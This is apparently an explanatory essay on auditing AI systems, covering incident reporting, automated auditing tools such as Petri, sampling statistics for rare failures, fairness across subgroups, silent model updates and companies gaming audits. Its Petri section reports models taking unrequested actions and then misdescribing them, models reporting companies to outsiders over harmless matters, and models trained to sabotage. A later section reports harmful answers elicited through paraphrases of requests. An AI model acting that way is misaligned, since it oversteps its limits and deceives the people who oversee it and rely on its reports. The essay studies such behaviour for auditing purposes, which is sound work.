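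Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, though future incidents may not be. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* confirms that OpenAI notified the European authorities. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes death, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights. But a broader list can be harder to apply. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined, and that industry has complained of confusion about what to report.

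Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the public's or the government's understanding of the risks, such as an unexpected event or a security failure. They accept that a duty this wide suits only light reports, and would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. This seems sensible, because an unnecessary short report takes little effort. But companies would still have to decide for themselves what counts as unexpected.

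### Searching without a fixed list

An auditor can also investigate without starting from a list. Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022), in *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, compare two kinds of audit to police work. In a "Bobby" audit, the auditor checks a precise rule, like a constable looking for badly parked cars. "Show no adverts to a user who gives an age below nine" can be checked this way, but "show no shocking videos" to the same user can't, because no formula defines "shocking". A "Sherlock" audit is an open investigation. The auditor sends the system many specially chosen inputs, uses the answers to build a local imitation of it, and studies the imitation for anything suspicious. On a flight-search site that sorts results by an unexplained "relevance", an auditor could look for whatever best explains the order, and might discover that the site favours one airline.

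Findings from a Sherlock audit are harder to use in court. In a Bobby audit, one input and its forbidden output are enough to prove a violation, while a Sherlock audit depends on interpretation and on how closely the imitation matches the original. Working mainly from French law, Le Merrer and colleagues expect courts to give Sherlock audits little weight and consider them more suitable for whistleblowing. The auditor also still needs a standard, because their formal outline ends by comparing the findings with a set of acceptable situations. But the auditor can apply that standard with the evidence in hand, and recognising a harm is usually easier than thinking of it beforehand.

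Ordinary users sometimes recognise harms that professionals miss. Shen and colleagues describe a team that spent many months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system. The team learned only after release that the system was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches". Auditors may lack the background to notice such an error, or may never see the system in the setting where it matters. Shen and colleagues think users are most effective when they have varied experiences and investigate together.

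Users can do this only when the harm is visible to them. People investigated Booking.com because its hotel ratings didn't match what they expected. An applicant whom the CV screener rejects has no other decisions to compare with their own. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release mostly liked it. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that some user-led audits stop before anyone fixes the problem. Even successful audits usually begin after the system is in use, when it may already have hurt people.

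AI agents can search for problematic outcomes before release, much faster than people can. With Petri, a researcher writes a seed instruction, which describes a situation to explore in a few sentences. An auditor model then plays the user, invents tools and documents, and holds a long conversation with the model being examined. A judge model scores the transcript on predefined dimensions such as deception, and people read the transcripts that look most worrying.

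The first trial used 111 seed instructions on 14 models, and some of its findings were so odd that few people would have listed them in advance. In one set of simulations, Anthropic placed models inside invented companies and left evidence of wrongdoing in the companies' files. Several models tried to report the company to outsiders, and some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic had seen models report wrongdoing before, but varying the details showed that they were responding partly to how the story was set up and not only to the harm.

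Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, including some about collusion between AI agents. Two auditor models produced 362 transcripts for each model tested, and three judges scored every transcript, giving 1,086 scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best overall. xAI's Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users, and researchers who read its transcripts found that it repeatedly took actions nobody had requested and then misdescribed them when questioned. Newer models have since replaced these. The scores do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Anthropic says their absolute values depend on how many seed instructions could provoke each behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

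It is also awkward for a developer to run an audit in which its own model comes out among the best. In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others would see the results as neutral. By then Anthropic had also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines chosen behaviours in more depth. Bloom should improve measurement of outcomes already listed, but finding new ones still depends on the wider search.

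### Can a judge find what it was not told to recognise?

An automated search can miss an unlisted harm in two ways. The auditor model may never create a situation in which the harm occurs, or the judge may not flag the harm when it does occur. More seed instructions help with the first problem but not the second.

A judge can notice a harm that its instructions don't name. Petri's dimensions include broad ones, such as "concerning" behaviour, and a language model has been trained on a great deal of human writing about what people find wrong. It could probably flag an assistant that blackmails someone even if its instructions didn't mention blackmail. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for open-ended auditing. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic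 and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. But five models are very few, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. People who audit AI models also already worry about sabotage.

The judge is less likely to catch harms that look like good behaviour. Without instructions about sycophancy, it might score the over-agreeable GPT-4o as warm and supportive, much as the trial users did. Other harms depend on facts outside the conversation. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite a benchmark on which existing lie detectors systematically failed on some types of lie, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. A judge that reads a confident false statement about yesterday's sales figures can't tell that it is false unless it can see the figures.

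Some harms are visible only across many transcripts. Each of the CV screener's decisions may look defensible, and the gap between men and women appears only when someone counts the decisions for each group. The same would be true of an assistant that recommends slightly lower salaries to women. A judge that scores conversations one at a time can't detect such gaps, however capable it is. Someone has to think of comparing the groups, which amounts to putting the outcome on a list.

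Human readers can partly compensate for this. Anthropic found Petri most valuable when people combined the scores with careful reading of the transcripts. But people who read only the transcripts the judge flagged will miss the problems it missed. An auditor could also read a random sample of the transcripts that scored well, and ask people from outside the company to do the same. Researchers could test the judge more directly by training a model to cause an unusual harm, leaving that harm out of the judge's instructions, and counting how often the judge flags it.

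## Does the behaviour an auditor samples speak for the rest?

Even if the list of outcomes is complete, the auditee is honest and nobody changes the system after the audit, the auditor has seen only some of the system's behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on what the verdict claims. A verdict about an average needs a few thousand cases, however complicated the model, but one about rare failures, small groups or unfamiliar requests is much harder to support.

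### Averages

Imagine that an auditor wants to know what share of the assistant's answers contain a factual error. The developer has kept last month's requests, so there is a fixed population to sample. The auditor draws *n* requests at random, gets one answer to each, and scores it 1 if it contains an error and 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that the average score in the sample differs from the true share by ε or more:

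chance of a difference of ε or more ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²)

If the auditor accepts a chance δ of being that far out, the right-hand side must be no larger than δ. Solving for *n* gives the number of requests needed:

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 2 percentage points and 95 per cent confidence, ε is 0.02, δ is 0.05 and *n* is about 4,600. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the required sample size.

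The formula doesn't include the number of parameters in the model or the number of requests people could make, so the same 4,600 cases would do for the CV screener's overall invitation rate. Estimating the demographic parity gap takes more, about 9,200 CVs from each group by a similar calculation, because both groups' rates are uncertain. These figures are cautious, since Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the least favourable invitation rate. If the screener invites about 30 per cent of applicants, the usual approximation gives about 2,000 cases instead of 4,600.

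In *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, Cen and Alur say one benefit of black-box audits is that they work the same way whatever the mechanism inside the system. This is right for averages. Ajarra and Basu (2026) make a similar point about gaps between groups in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. If an auditor estimates each group's average directly, the number of queries depends on the number of groups and the accuracy required, but not on the model's complexity. The auditor still has to draw cases at random from the population the verdict covers and score them correctly.

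### Rare failures

A sample of 4,600 answers is of little use for measuring a failure that happens once in a million answers, because the margin of error, 2 percentage points, is 20,000 times the failure rate. Shrinking the margin to one in a million would take almost two trillion answers, according to Hoeffding's inequality.

An auditor who sees no failures at all can use a better calculation. If each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can rule out any *p* for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The limit is where

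(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out, with 95% confidence | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
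| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A single failure in the sample raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below one in a million from 3 million to about 4.7 million. A system therefore has to fail much less often than once in a million trials to be likely to pass. Even one that fails once in ten million trials on average has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 million.

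This is manageable for the CV screener. If its file-reading program handles 3,000 sample CVs without dropping a page, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. A rate of one in 1,000 would affect about two people in a round of 1,800 applicants. The assistant is harder because people use it so much. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At a failure rate of one in a million, even a service with a million daily queries would produce about one harmful answer a day.

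The rule of three applies equally to a simple program and a complex model, but an auditor can also check a simple program by reading its code. If the program contains a rule that blocks adverts for users under nine, the auditor can read the rule and check that nothing bypasses it, without trying every possible user. With a learned model, the auditor usually has to rely on the trials.

Angell and colleagues showed how misleading a few trials can be. They put 313 harmful requests, such as one for help writing a deceptive email to get someone's bank details, to five fairly small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. All five had had safety training, and none of the requests used tricks to get around it. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6 per cent of the requests when it answered each one once, always choosing the most likely next word. When it gave 10,000 answers per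 request, choosing words partly at random, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the best of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

Another language model judged these answers, and its mistakes matter more as the number of answers grows. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The judge seems to have done better than this, at least on Olmo-3-7B's answers, since that error rate would have pushed the model's result well above 17.9 per cent. But an auditor who runs millions of trials needs either a judge with an error rate far below the failure rate being measured, or people to check every answer the judge flags.

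### Groups within groups

An acceptable average can also hide a badly treated group. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it accepts half of men, half of women, half of Black people and half of white people. It therefore passes comparisons by race alone or gender alone, even though it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

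An auditor could check combinations of attributes too, but there are many. For each of ten yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require a "yes", require a "no", or ignore the attribute. That makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 definitions. One of them ignores all ten attributes and so includes everybody, which leaves 59,048 groups.

The sample needn't grow nearly as fast as the number of groups. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 5 per cent, the auditor can divide δ by 59,048. Because *n* depends on the logarithm of δ, it rises only from about 4,600 to about 18,300. A sample of that size is enough to estimate the share of all applicants who both belong to a given group and get an invitation, to within 2 percentage points for every group at once.

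A sample of 18,300 applicants is too small to estimate the invitation rate *within* a small group, since a group that makes up 1 per cent of applicants would supply only about 183 of them. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem through their definition of fairness. They take the difference between a group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, multiply it by the group's share of the population, and set a limit on the product. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1 per cent of applicants can never exceed it, even if the screener rejects every member. New York City allows audits to leave out categories below 2 per cent, which has a similar effect. Both approaches make the statistics more reliable but give less protection to small groups, who may have the most reason to want an audit.

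An auditor cannot demand equal treatment for every conceivable group. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misjudged. They therefore consider only groups that can be defined fairly simply by protected attributes, such as race or disability.

The remaining obstacle is computing time. A computer can check 59,048 groups quickly, but 50 attributes would define about 7 × 10²³, so the auditor would need a way to find a badly treated group without checking each one. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts a yes-or-no outcome somewhat better than guessing when there may be no perfect rule.

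If the screener invites half of all applicants but only 30 per cent of a group that makes up a fifth of them, it must invite 55 per cent of everyone else. Someone who predicts rejection for the group and an invitation for everyone else will then be right 58 per cent of the time, which is better than a coin toss. Conversely, if some combination of protected attributes predicts the screener's decisions better than a coin toss, it picks out people whom the screener treats differently. So a method that reliably solves either problem will solve the other.

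Researchers had already shown that weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for simple combinations of attributes. The equivalence carries that result over to auditing. Under standard assumptions about which problems computers can't solve quickly, there are populations for which no algorithm can always find a mistreated group in a reasonable time. (Here "reasonable" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.)

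Real populations may be easier to audit. People routinely train useful models on problems that are hard in the worst case, and an auditor can use the same methods to search for mistreated groups. Kearns and colleagues did this with simple regressions on a dataset about communities and crime, using 18 protected attributes, and found that it worked well. If the search finds a mistreated group, anyone can confirm it by counting, but if it finds none, the auditor can't be sure that none exists. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that in later experiments, common methods for making models fair often satisfied the limits for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations.

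An auditor can also save effort by choosing each query based on earlier answers, which researchers call active auditing. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), the auditor repeatedly works out the highest and lowest values of a fairness measure that fit the answers so far, then chooses the queries likely to narrow that range most.

Ajarra and Basu studied an auditor who wants to know where the differences between groups arise as well as how large they are on average. The auditor tries to learn a function that takes one person from each group and predicts how the model's decisions about them will differ. Ajarra and Basu proved that the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the set of functions the auditor has to choose among, however cleverly the auditor picks the queries and even if the model's owner answers honestly. One of the two quantities in their bound reflects how many separate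 exceptions the set allows, where each exception would show up on a single query and nowhere else. If there are 50 places where such an exception could be, and each matters for the accuracy required, an auditor who has checked 49 still doesn't know whether there is an exception at the last. An auditor who only needs to estimate the average gap can ignore this complexity.

### Small changes of wording

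For the assistant, the untried cases include rewordings of requests the auditor did try. Several recent experiments measured how much such rewordings change a model's answers.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing the right answers, for example by adding typos and extra spaces or having a language model paraphrase the question. For each type of change, they recorded the largest drop in a model's score and averaged it over six multiple-choice tests. Changes to individual words, including typos and spacing, lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 percentage points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5 by about 9.3 points. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, and the scores of most open-weight models they tested fell by less than 1 point. GPT-5's score fell by 5.7 points, though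 the researchers ran it with minimal reasoning. They also suggest that paraphrases by a language model may be unusually easy for other models to understand, in which case people's rewordings could have a larger effect.

These drops are modest, but they can matter when an audit compares systems. A single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring has exaggerated how much models' performance varies with the wording of their instructions. A program that looks for an answer in one exact format may reject a correct answer in another. They tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions. On one science test, the score of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under a conventional scoring method. When another language model judged the answers, the standard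 deviation of Gemma 2's scores fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

But individual answers can change even when the average score stays steady. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 versions of the instructions or wrong under all 12. For the other 27 per cent, some versions led to a right answer and others to a wrong one. The models always chose their most likely next word, so randomness doesn't explain the difference. An auditor could therefore rely on the overall score from one version, but would often be wrong to assume that a particular correct answer would stay correct under another.

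Some behaviour may be more stable when prompts are reworded. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers paraphrased 262 prompts about decisions and asked four models to respond to each paraphrase four times. They found no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the subject of the decision first. They had discarded any paraphrase that either of two judges rejected, and they warn that other rewordings could still have an effect.

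Refusals of harmful requests seem to be less stable. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick the models, and estimated how likely each version was to get a harmful answer. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but about a 19 per cent chance when asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread".

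That was the worst of the 25 paraphrases, and an estimate as small as one in a million is hard to check. Still, when Angell and colleagues sampled answers to the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts. The example also suggests why an average test score can be steady while safety isn't. If people used the 25 paraphrases equally often and the other 24 were as safe as the original request, about 0.8 per cent of answers would be harmful, and almost all of those would come from one wording. An auditor who tried only the original wording could run 100,000 trials and probably see no failures, so a large sample helps only if it includes the different ways people ask.

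### Looking for failures on purpose

An auditor can search for rare failures, as red teams do, instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. The auditor tries requests and keeps varying the ones that come closest to causing a failure. This may find in an afternoon a failure that would take millions of random trials to appear, and one failure is enough to disprove a claim that the assistant *never* does something.

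A search doesn't tell the auditor how common the failure is. The overall failure rate is a sum over all possible requests:

failure rate = sum of (share of use that the request makes up × chance that the request causes a failure)

Suppose that an auditor writes 100 devious requests and the system responds to 40 of them by helping with a cyberattack. The 40 per cent figure mostly reflects how good the auditor was at writing devious requests. The auditor has learned something about how the system handles those 100 requests, but nothing about how often similar requests occur in real use. If one real request in a thousand resembles them, the failure rate from this source is about one in 2,500. If one in a billion does, the rate is about one in 2.5 billion.

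Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can mislead by finding behaviour too rare ever to come up in practice, or by missing behaviour because the auditor looked in the wrong place. An unsuccessful search also has no equivalent of the rule of three, since the requests weren't randomly sampled.

For accidental harms, such as bad medical advice to someone who asked in good faith, the auditor needs to know how often the system fails in ordinary use. But if criminals will search for weaknesses as hard as the auditor did, a request that produces harmful output is dangerous even if no ordinary user would ever write it. In that case, a better measure is how much time and skill the search took.

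Angell and colleagues found a way to look for failures on purpose and still recover a rate, at least for one request at a time. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it wrote, so that harmful answers became more likely. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and corrected for the alteration. For any answer *x*, they could calculate its probability under the original model, *p*(*x*), and under the unsafe one, *q*(*x*). With *k* sampled answers, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the original model is

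(1/*k*) × sum over the harmful answers of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely under the unsafe version of the model than under the version being audited, it counts as a thousandth of a failure. Statisticians call this method importance sampling. It worked because Angell and colleagues knew exactly how much they had changed the odds of each answer, whereas someone who writes devious requests doesn't know how much those requests change the odds.

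The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a chance of about one in 10,000. But the method requires white-box access, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on single requests to models that don't reason before answering. An auditor also still has to find out how often people make each kind of request, which is the first factor in the sum.

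### Forecasting from small samples

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures in a large number of uses from a small test in which none occurred. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both have produced only refusals so far, but one could have a probability of 1 in a billion and the other a probability of 1 in 200. The second query is a warning, even though the auditor hasn't yet seen the model fail on it.

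Measuring such small chances by repeated sampling would take a lot of computation. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one harmful sentence in advance and calculated the probability that the model would write it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so this calculation takes only one run of the model.

They then looked at how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. As the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will shrink by a third with each further tenfold increase, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 1.7 per cent chance of producing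 the harmful sentence, compared with 0.01 per cent for the worst of the first 1,000.

They convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They then take the ten highest scores from the test, plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, which they extend to make the forecast. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, and for one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the plotted points should fall roughly on a straight line.

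To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write up to 100,000 queries about how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, which suggests that some were very far out. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the new method, and this difference may matter more for safety.

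An error of a factor of 50 would be too large for setting an insurance premium, but it can be acceptable when deciding whether to release a model if the forecast is a thousand times above or below what the developer would accept. Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose which of two models should write the queries in a search for failures, a cheap one that could write many or an expensive one that could write fewer. When the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, the forecasts were right 79 per cent of the time.

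The probability of one chosen sentence is an imperfect stand-in for the probability of a harmful answer, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled complete answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues addressed the same problem with importance sampling, which they used to estimate the risk of 7,725 paraphrased requests. From 30 per cent of the requests, they forecast the worst risks in the other 70 per cent reasonably well. That was a much easier task, since the forecast covered only a little over twice as many requests as it was based on.

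All these forecasts assume that test queries and queries in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the way people use a model changes after release, and they point out that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The ten highest scores also vary from one test set to another, so two auditors with different samples could get quite different forecasts.

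Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, because checking a longer extrapolation would have required millions or billions of queries. They expect the method to extend to larger numbers, and it may. But going from 1,000 test queries to a billion uses covers six orders of magnitude, and a linear trend over the first three doesn't guarantee that the trend stays linear over the rest. An auditor could shorten the extrapolation by testing more queries, but would need about a million to keep a forecast for a billion uses within the range that Jones and colleagues tried.

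## Is the audited system the one people use?

Even a perfect sample shows only how a system behaved towards the auditor at the time of sampling. The developer may have updated the system since, or the company may have deliberately replaced it with a less fair one. Even an unchanged system may treat auditors differently from ordinary users. Each problem needs its own remedy, because a method that detects a replaced model can miss one that behaves better when audited.

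### Updates and silent changes

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When asked whether numbers were prime, GPT-4 was right 84.0 per cent of the time in March but only 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four, and its June version skipped the step-by-step reasoning that the instructions asked for and the March version had provided.

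Many readers of the study concluded that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers tested in the study's first version were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" gets full marks and one that always answers "composite" gets none, though neither can do the maths. When they also tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, the update had changed the model's behaviour but not its ability. A model gets its abilities mainly from its initial training, which is too expensive to repeat, whereas developers regularly adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning.

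The figures of 84.0 and 51.1 per cent come from a revised version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. But they don't show that the March version could identify primes. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Calling all of these composite and every other number prime would score about 84 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with small factors, which rules out that shortcut.

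The change in behaviour matters to an auditor whether or not the model kept the ability. An update that made the CV screener reject most women would still harm them, even if the model could judge them fairly under different instructions.

OpenAI had at least labelled the two versions with different dates. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for changes that providers hadn't announced. They monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses where programs send requests to a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and asked for one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, along with the probabilities the model had assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps at least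 12 standard deviations above the average for that endpoint.

Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four affected open-weight models, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details. The method doesn't show whether a change matters to users. At one endpoint, for instance, the provider had probably only altered how the software splits text into tokens. An auditor would want to know about each of the 37 changes, but a change doesn't necessarily make an earlier audit out of date.

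Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, repeated a fairness audit from September 2025. In the original audit, four language models received a startup's pitch and a founder's profile, and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four-fifths as large as before.

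The prompts were identical in both years, so they can't explain the difference. But Facchini didn't record in 2025 which model the provider reported serving, and treats a hidden change at the provider as an interpretation, not an established cause. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes at OpenAI, but that doesn't rule one out, because their observations end in December 2025.

The newer models that Facchini tested also favoured elite founders, by varying amounts. A finding such as "these models favour elite universities" may therefore hold for later models, but the size of the effect needs to be measured again. This is a problem for audits that compare a number with a limit, such as the four-fifths rule. New York City accepts a bias audit for a year, but Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice before changing or retiring a model. In both cases that Facchini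 could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

Ordinary changes are often modest. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments* compared chatbots' ratings of American presidents' actions over time.

In this 2026 study, four of the chatbot set-ups shifted their ratings by an average of 0.46 to 0.62 points over 25 days. On any one day, they differed from other chatbots by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so switching chatbots changed a rating more than waiting did. Some of the shift may not come from the models, because the chatbots could search the web for news.

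An average can also hide a change in one kind of behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a model that changed while its name stayed the same. One component of its bias halved while another didn't move, and the model began to refuse two veterinary questions it had previously answered. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a larger change, which Kirgis and colleagues found when they tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name, which OpenAI can point at updated versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

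The parts around a model can change too. Assistants usually work under a system prompt, standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times. Chauvin and colleagues recount that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. An audit of Grok's parameters alone would have missed all three. The general-purpose assistant's developer can also change its system prompt without changing its parameters, or give it a new tool, such as access to a user's bank account, that makes an old mistake much more harmful.

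The CV screener is safer if the employer keeps the model on its own computers, where nobody else can retrain it. If the screener uses a language model rented from a provider, the employer is responsible for a system that the provider can change.

### When the company wants to mislead the auditor

A company can also show the auditor a fair screener and then use an unfair one. Yan and Zhang proposed a way to analyse this problem in 2022, and *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) extended it. In this analysis, the company first tells the auditor what class of model it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor then submits cases and records the decisions. Afterwards, the company may switch to any other model in the class that repeats every recorded decision. Otherwise, the auditor could expose the switch by submitting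 the same cases again.

Yan and Zhang require that the auditor's estimate be close to the audited model's true demographic parity gap, and that every model the company could switch to undetected have nearly the same gap.

Knowing the class can help an auditor a great deal. Suppose a screener invites everyone with more than a certain amount of work experience, and 1,000 applicants all have different amounts. An auditor who knows this can find the cut-off with ten queries, because each well-chosen query halves the range in which it could lie. The cut-off determines all the other decisions, and the company can't change any of them without using a model outside the class.

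Godinot and colleagues proved that this advantage disappears if the class can fit any data, meaning that it contains a model for every possible pattern of decisions. One recorded decision then gives the auditor no information about any other, much as one hash gives no information about the next. They measured how much room the company has by the distance between the highest and lowest gaps it could reach without contradicting a recorded decision:

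room for change = 2 − (share of men checked + share of women checked)

The gap here is positive if the screener favours men and negative if it favours women, so it can be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of width 2. With 500 men and 500 women, checking 100 of each narrows the range to a width of 1.6. The width is the same whichever people the auditor picks, so no strategy for choosing them can do better than picking at random.

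Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a company could widen a gap that already exists. However well the auditor chooses the cases, the company can increase the gap by at least

max{(*N* − *B*)/*s*<sub>max</sub>, 0}

*N* is the number of decisions the company could reverse to widen the gap, counting rejections in the favoured group and acceptances in the other group. *B* is the number of cases the auditor can check, and *s*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group. The "max" means that the result is zero if *B* exceeds *N*. The bound is exact when the groups are the same size.

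Suppose the screener accepts 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 0.1. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 200 rejected men and rejecting the 250 accepted women, so *N* is 450. If the auditor checks the best possible 200 cases, the company can still reverse the other 250 decisions, which raises the gap by 250/500, from 0.1 to 0.6. For example, if the auditor has checked all the rejected men, the company can reject every woman and still accept 60 per cent of men.

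Even this is optimistic for the auditor, who would need to know the decisions in order to choose the best cases. A sample made up entirely of rejected men would also be useless for measuring the gap. If the sample instead has the same mix of decisions as the whole population, only 45 per cent of the cases checked are ones that the company would want to reverse:

| Cases checked, out of 1,000 | Largest possible gap after the best choice of cases | Largest possible gap after a representative sample |
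|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 800 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The difference between the last two columns is consistent with the theorem that no strategy beats random sampling, because the theorem counts changes in both directions. Checking a rejected man stops the company from widening the gap, and checking an accepted man stops it from reversing the gap in women's favour. An auditor who concentrates on preventing one of these changes leaves the company more room to make the other.

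### What the worst case leaves out

The bound assumes a company with unlimited computing power that can assign any decision to any applicant and wants the widest gap it can get. Most employers instead want to hire good people cheaply, and one that rejected every woman would lose many good applicants. The company also needs a model that makes sensible decisions about new applicants who weren't on the original list. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary statistical models and neural networks, the gaps were always smaller than the bound.

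Godinot and colleagues also got some encouraging results from experiments on three datasets, covering students' exam results, reoffending and income. They tried 500 combinations of model type and settings, and let the auditor check a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, the settings that predicted new cases most accurately left the company almost no room to manipulate the gap. An honest company would probably choose such settings anyway, but a dishonest one could choose the settings that were hardest to audit, and in most cases this would reduce its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

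The framework also makes it easy for the company to cheat after the audit, because the auditor only repeats the old cases. A second random sample would quickly reveal a gap of 0.6. The results are best read as a warning about certificates that stay valid without further checks, particularly when the company knows which cases the auditor used. They don't show that most companies cheat, or that an auditor who returns with new cases would fail to catch those that do.

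### Behaviour under examination

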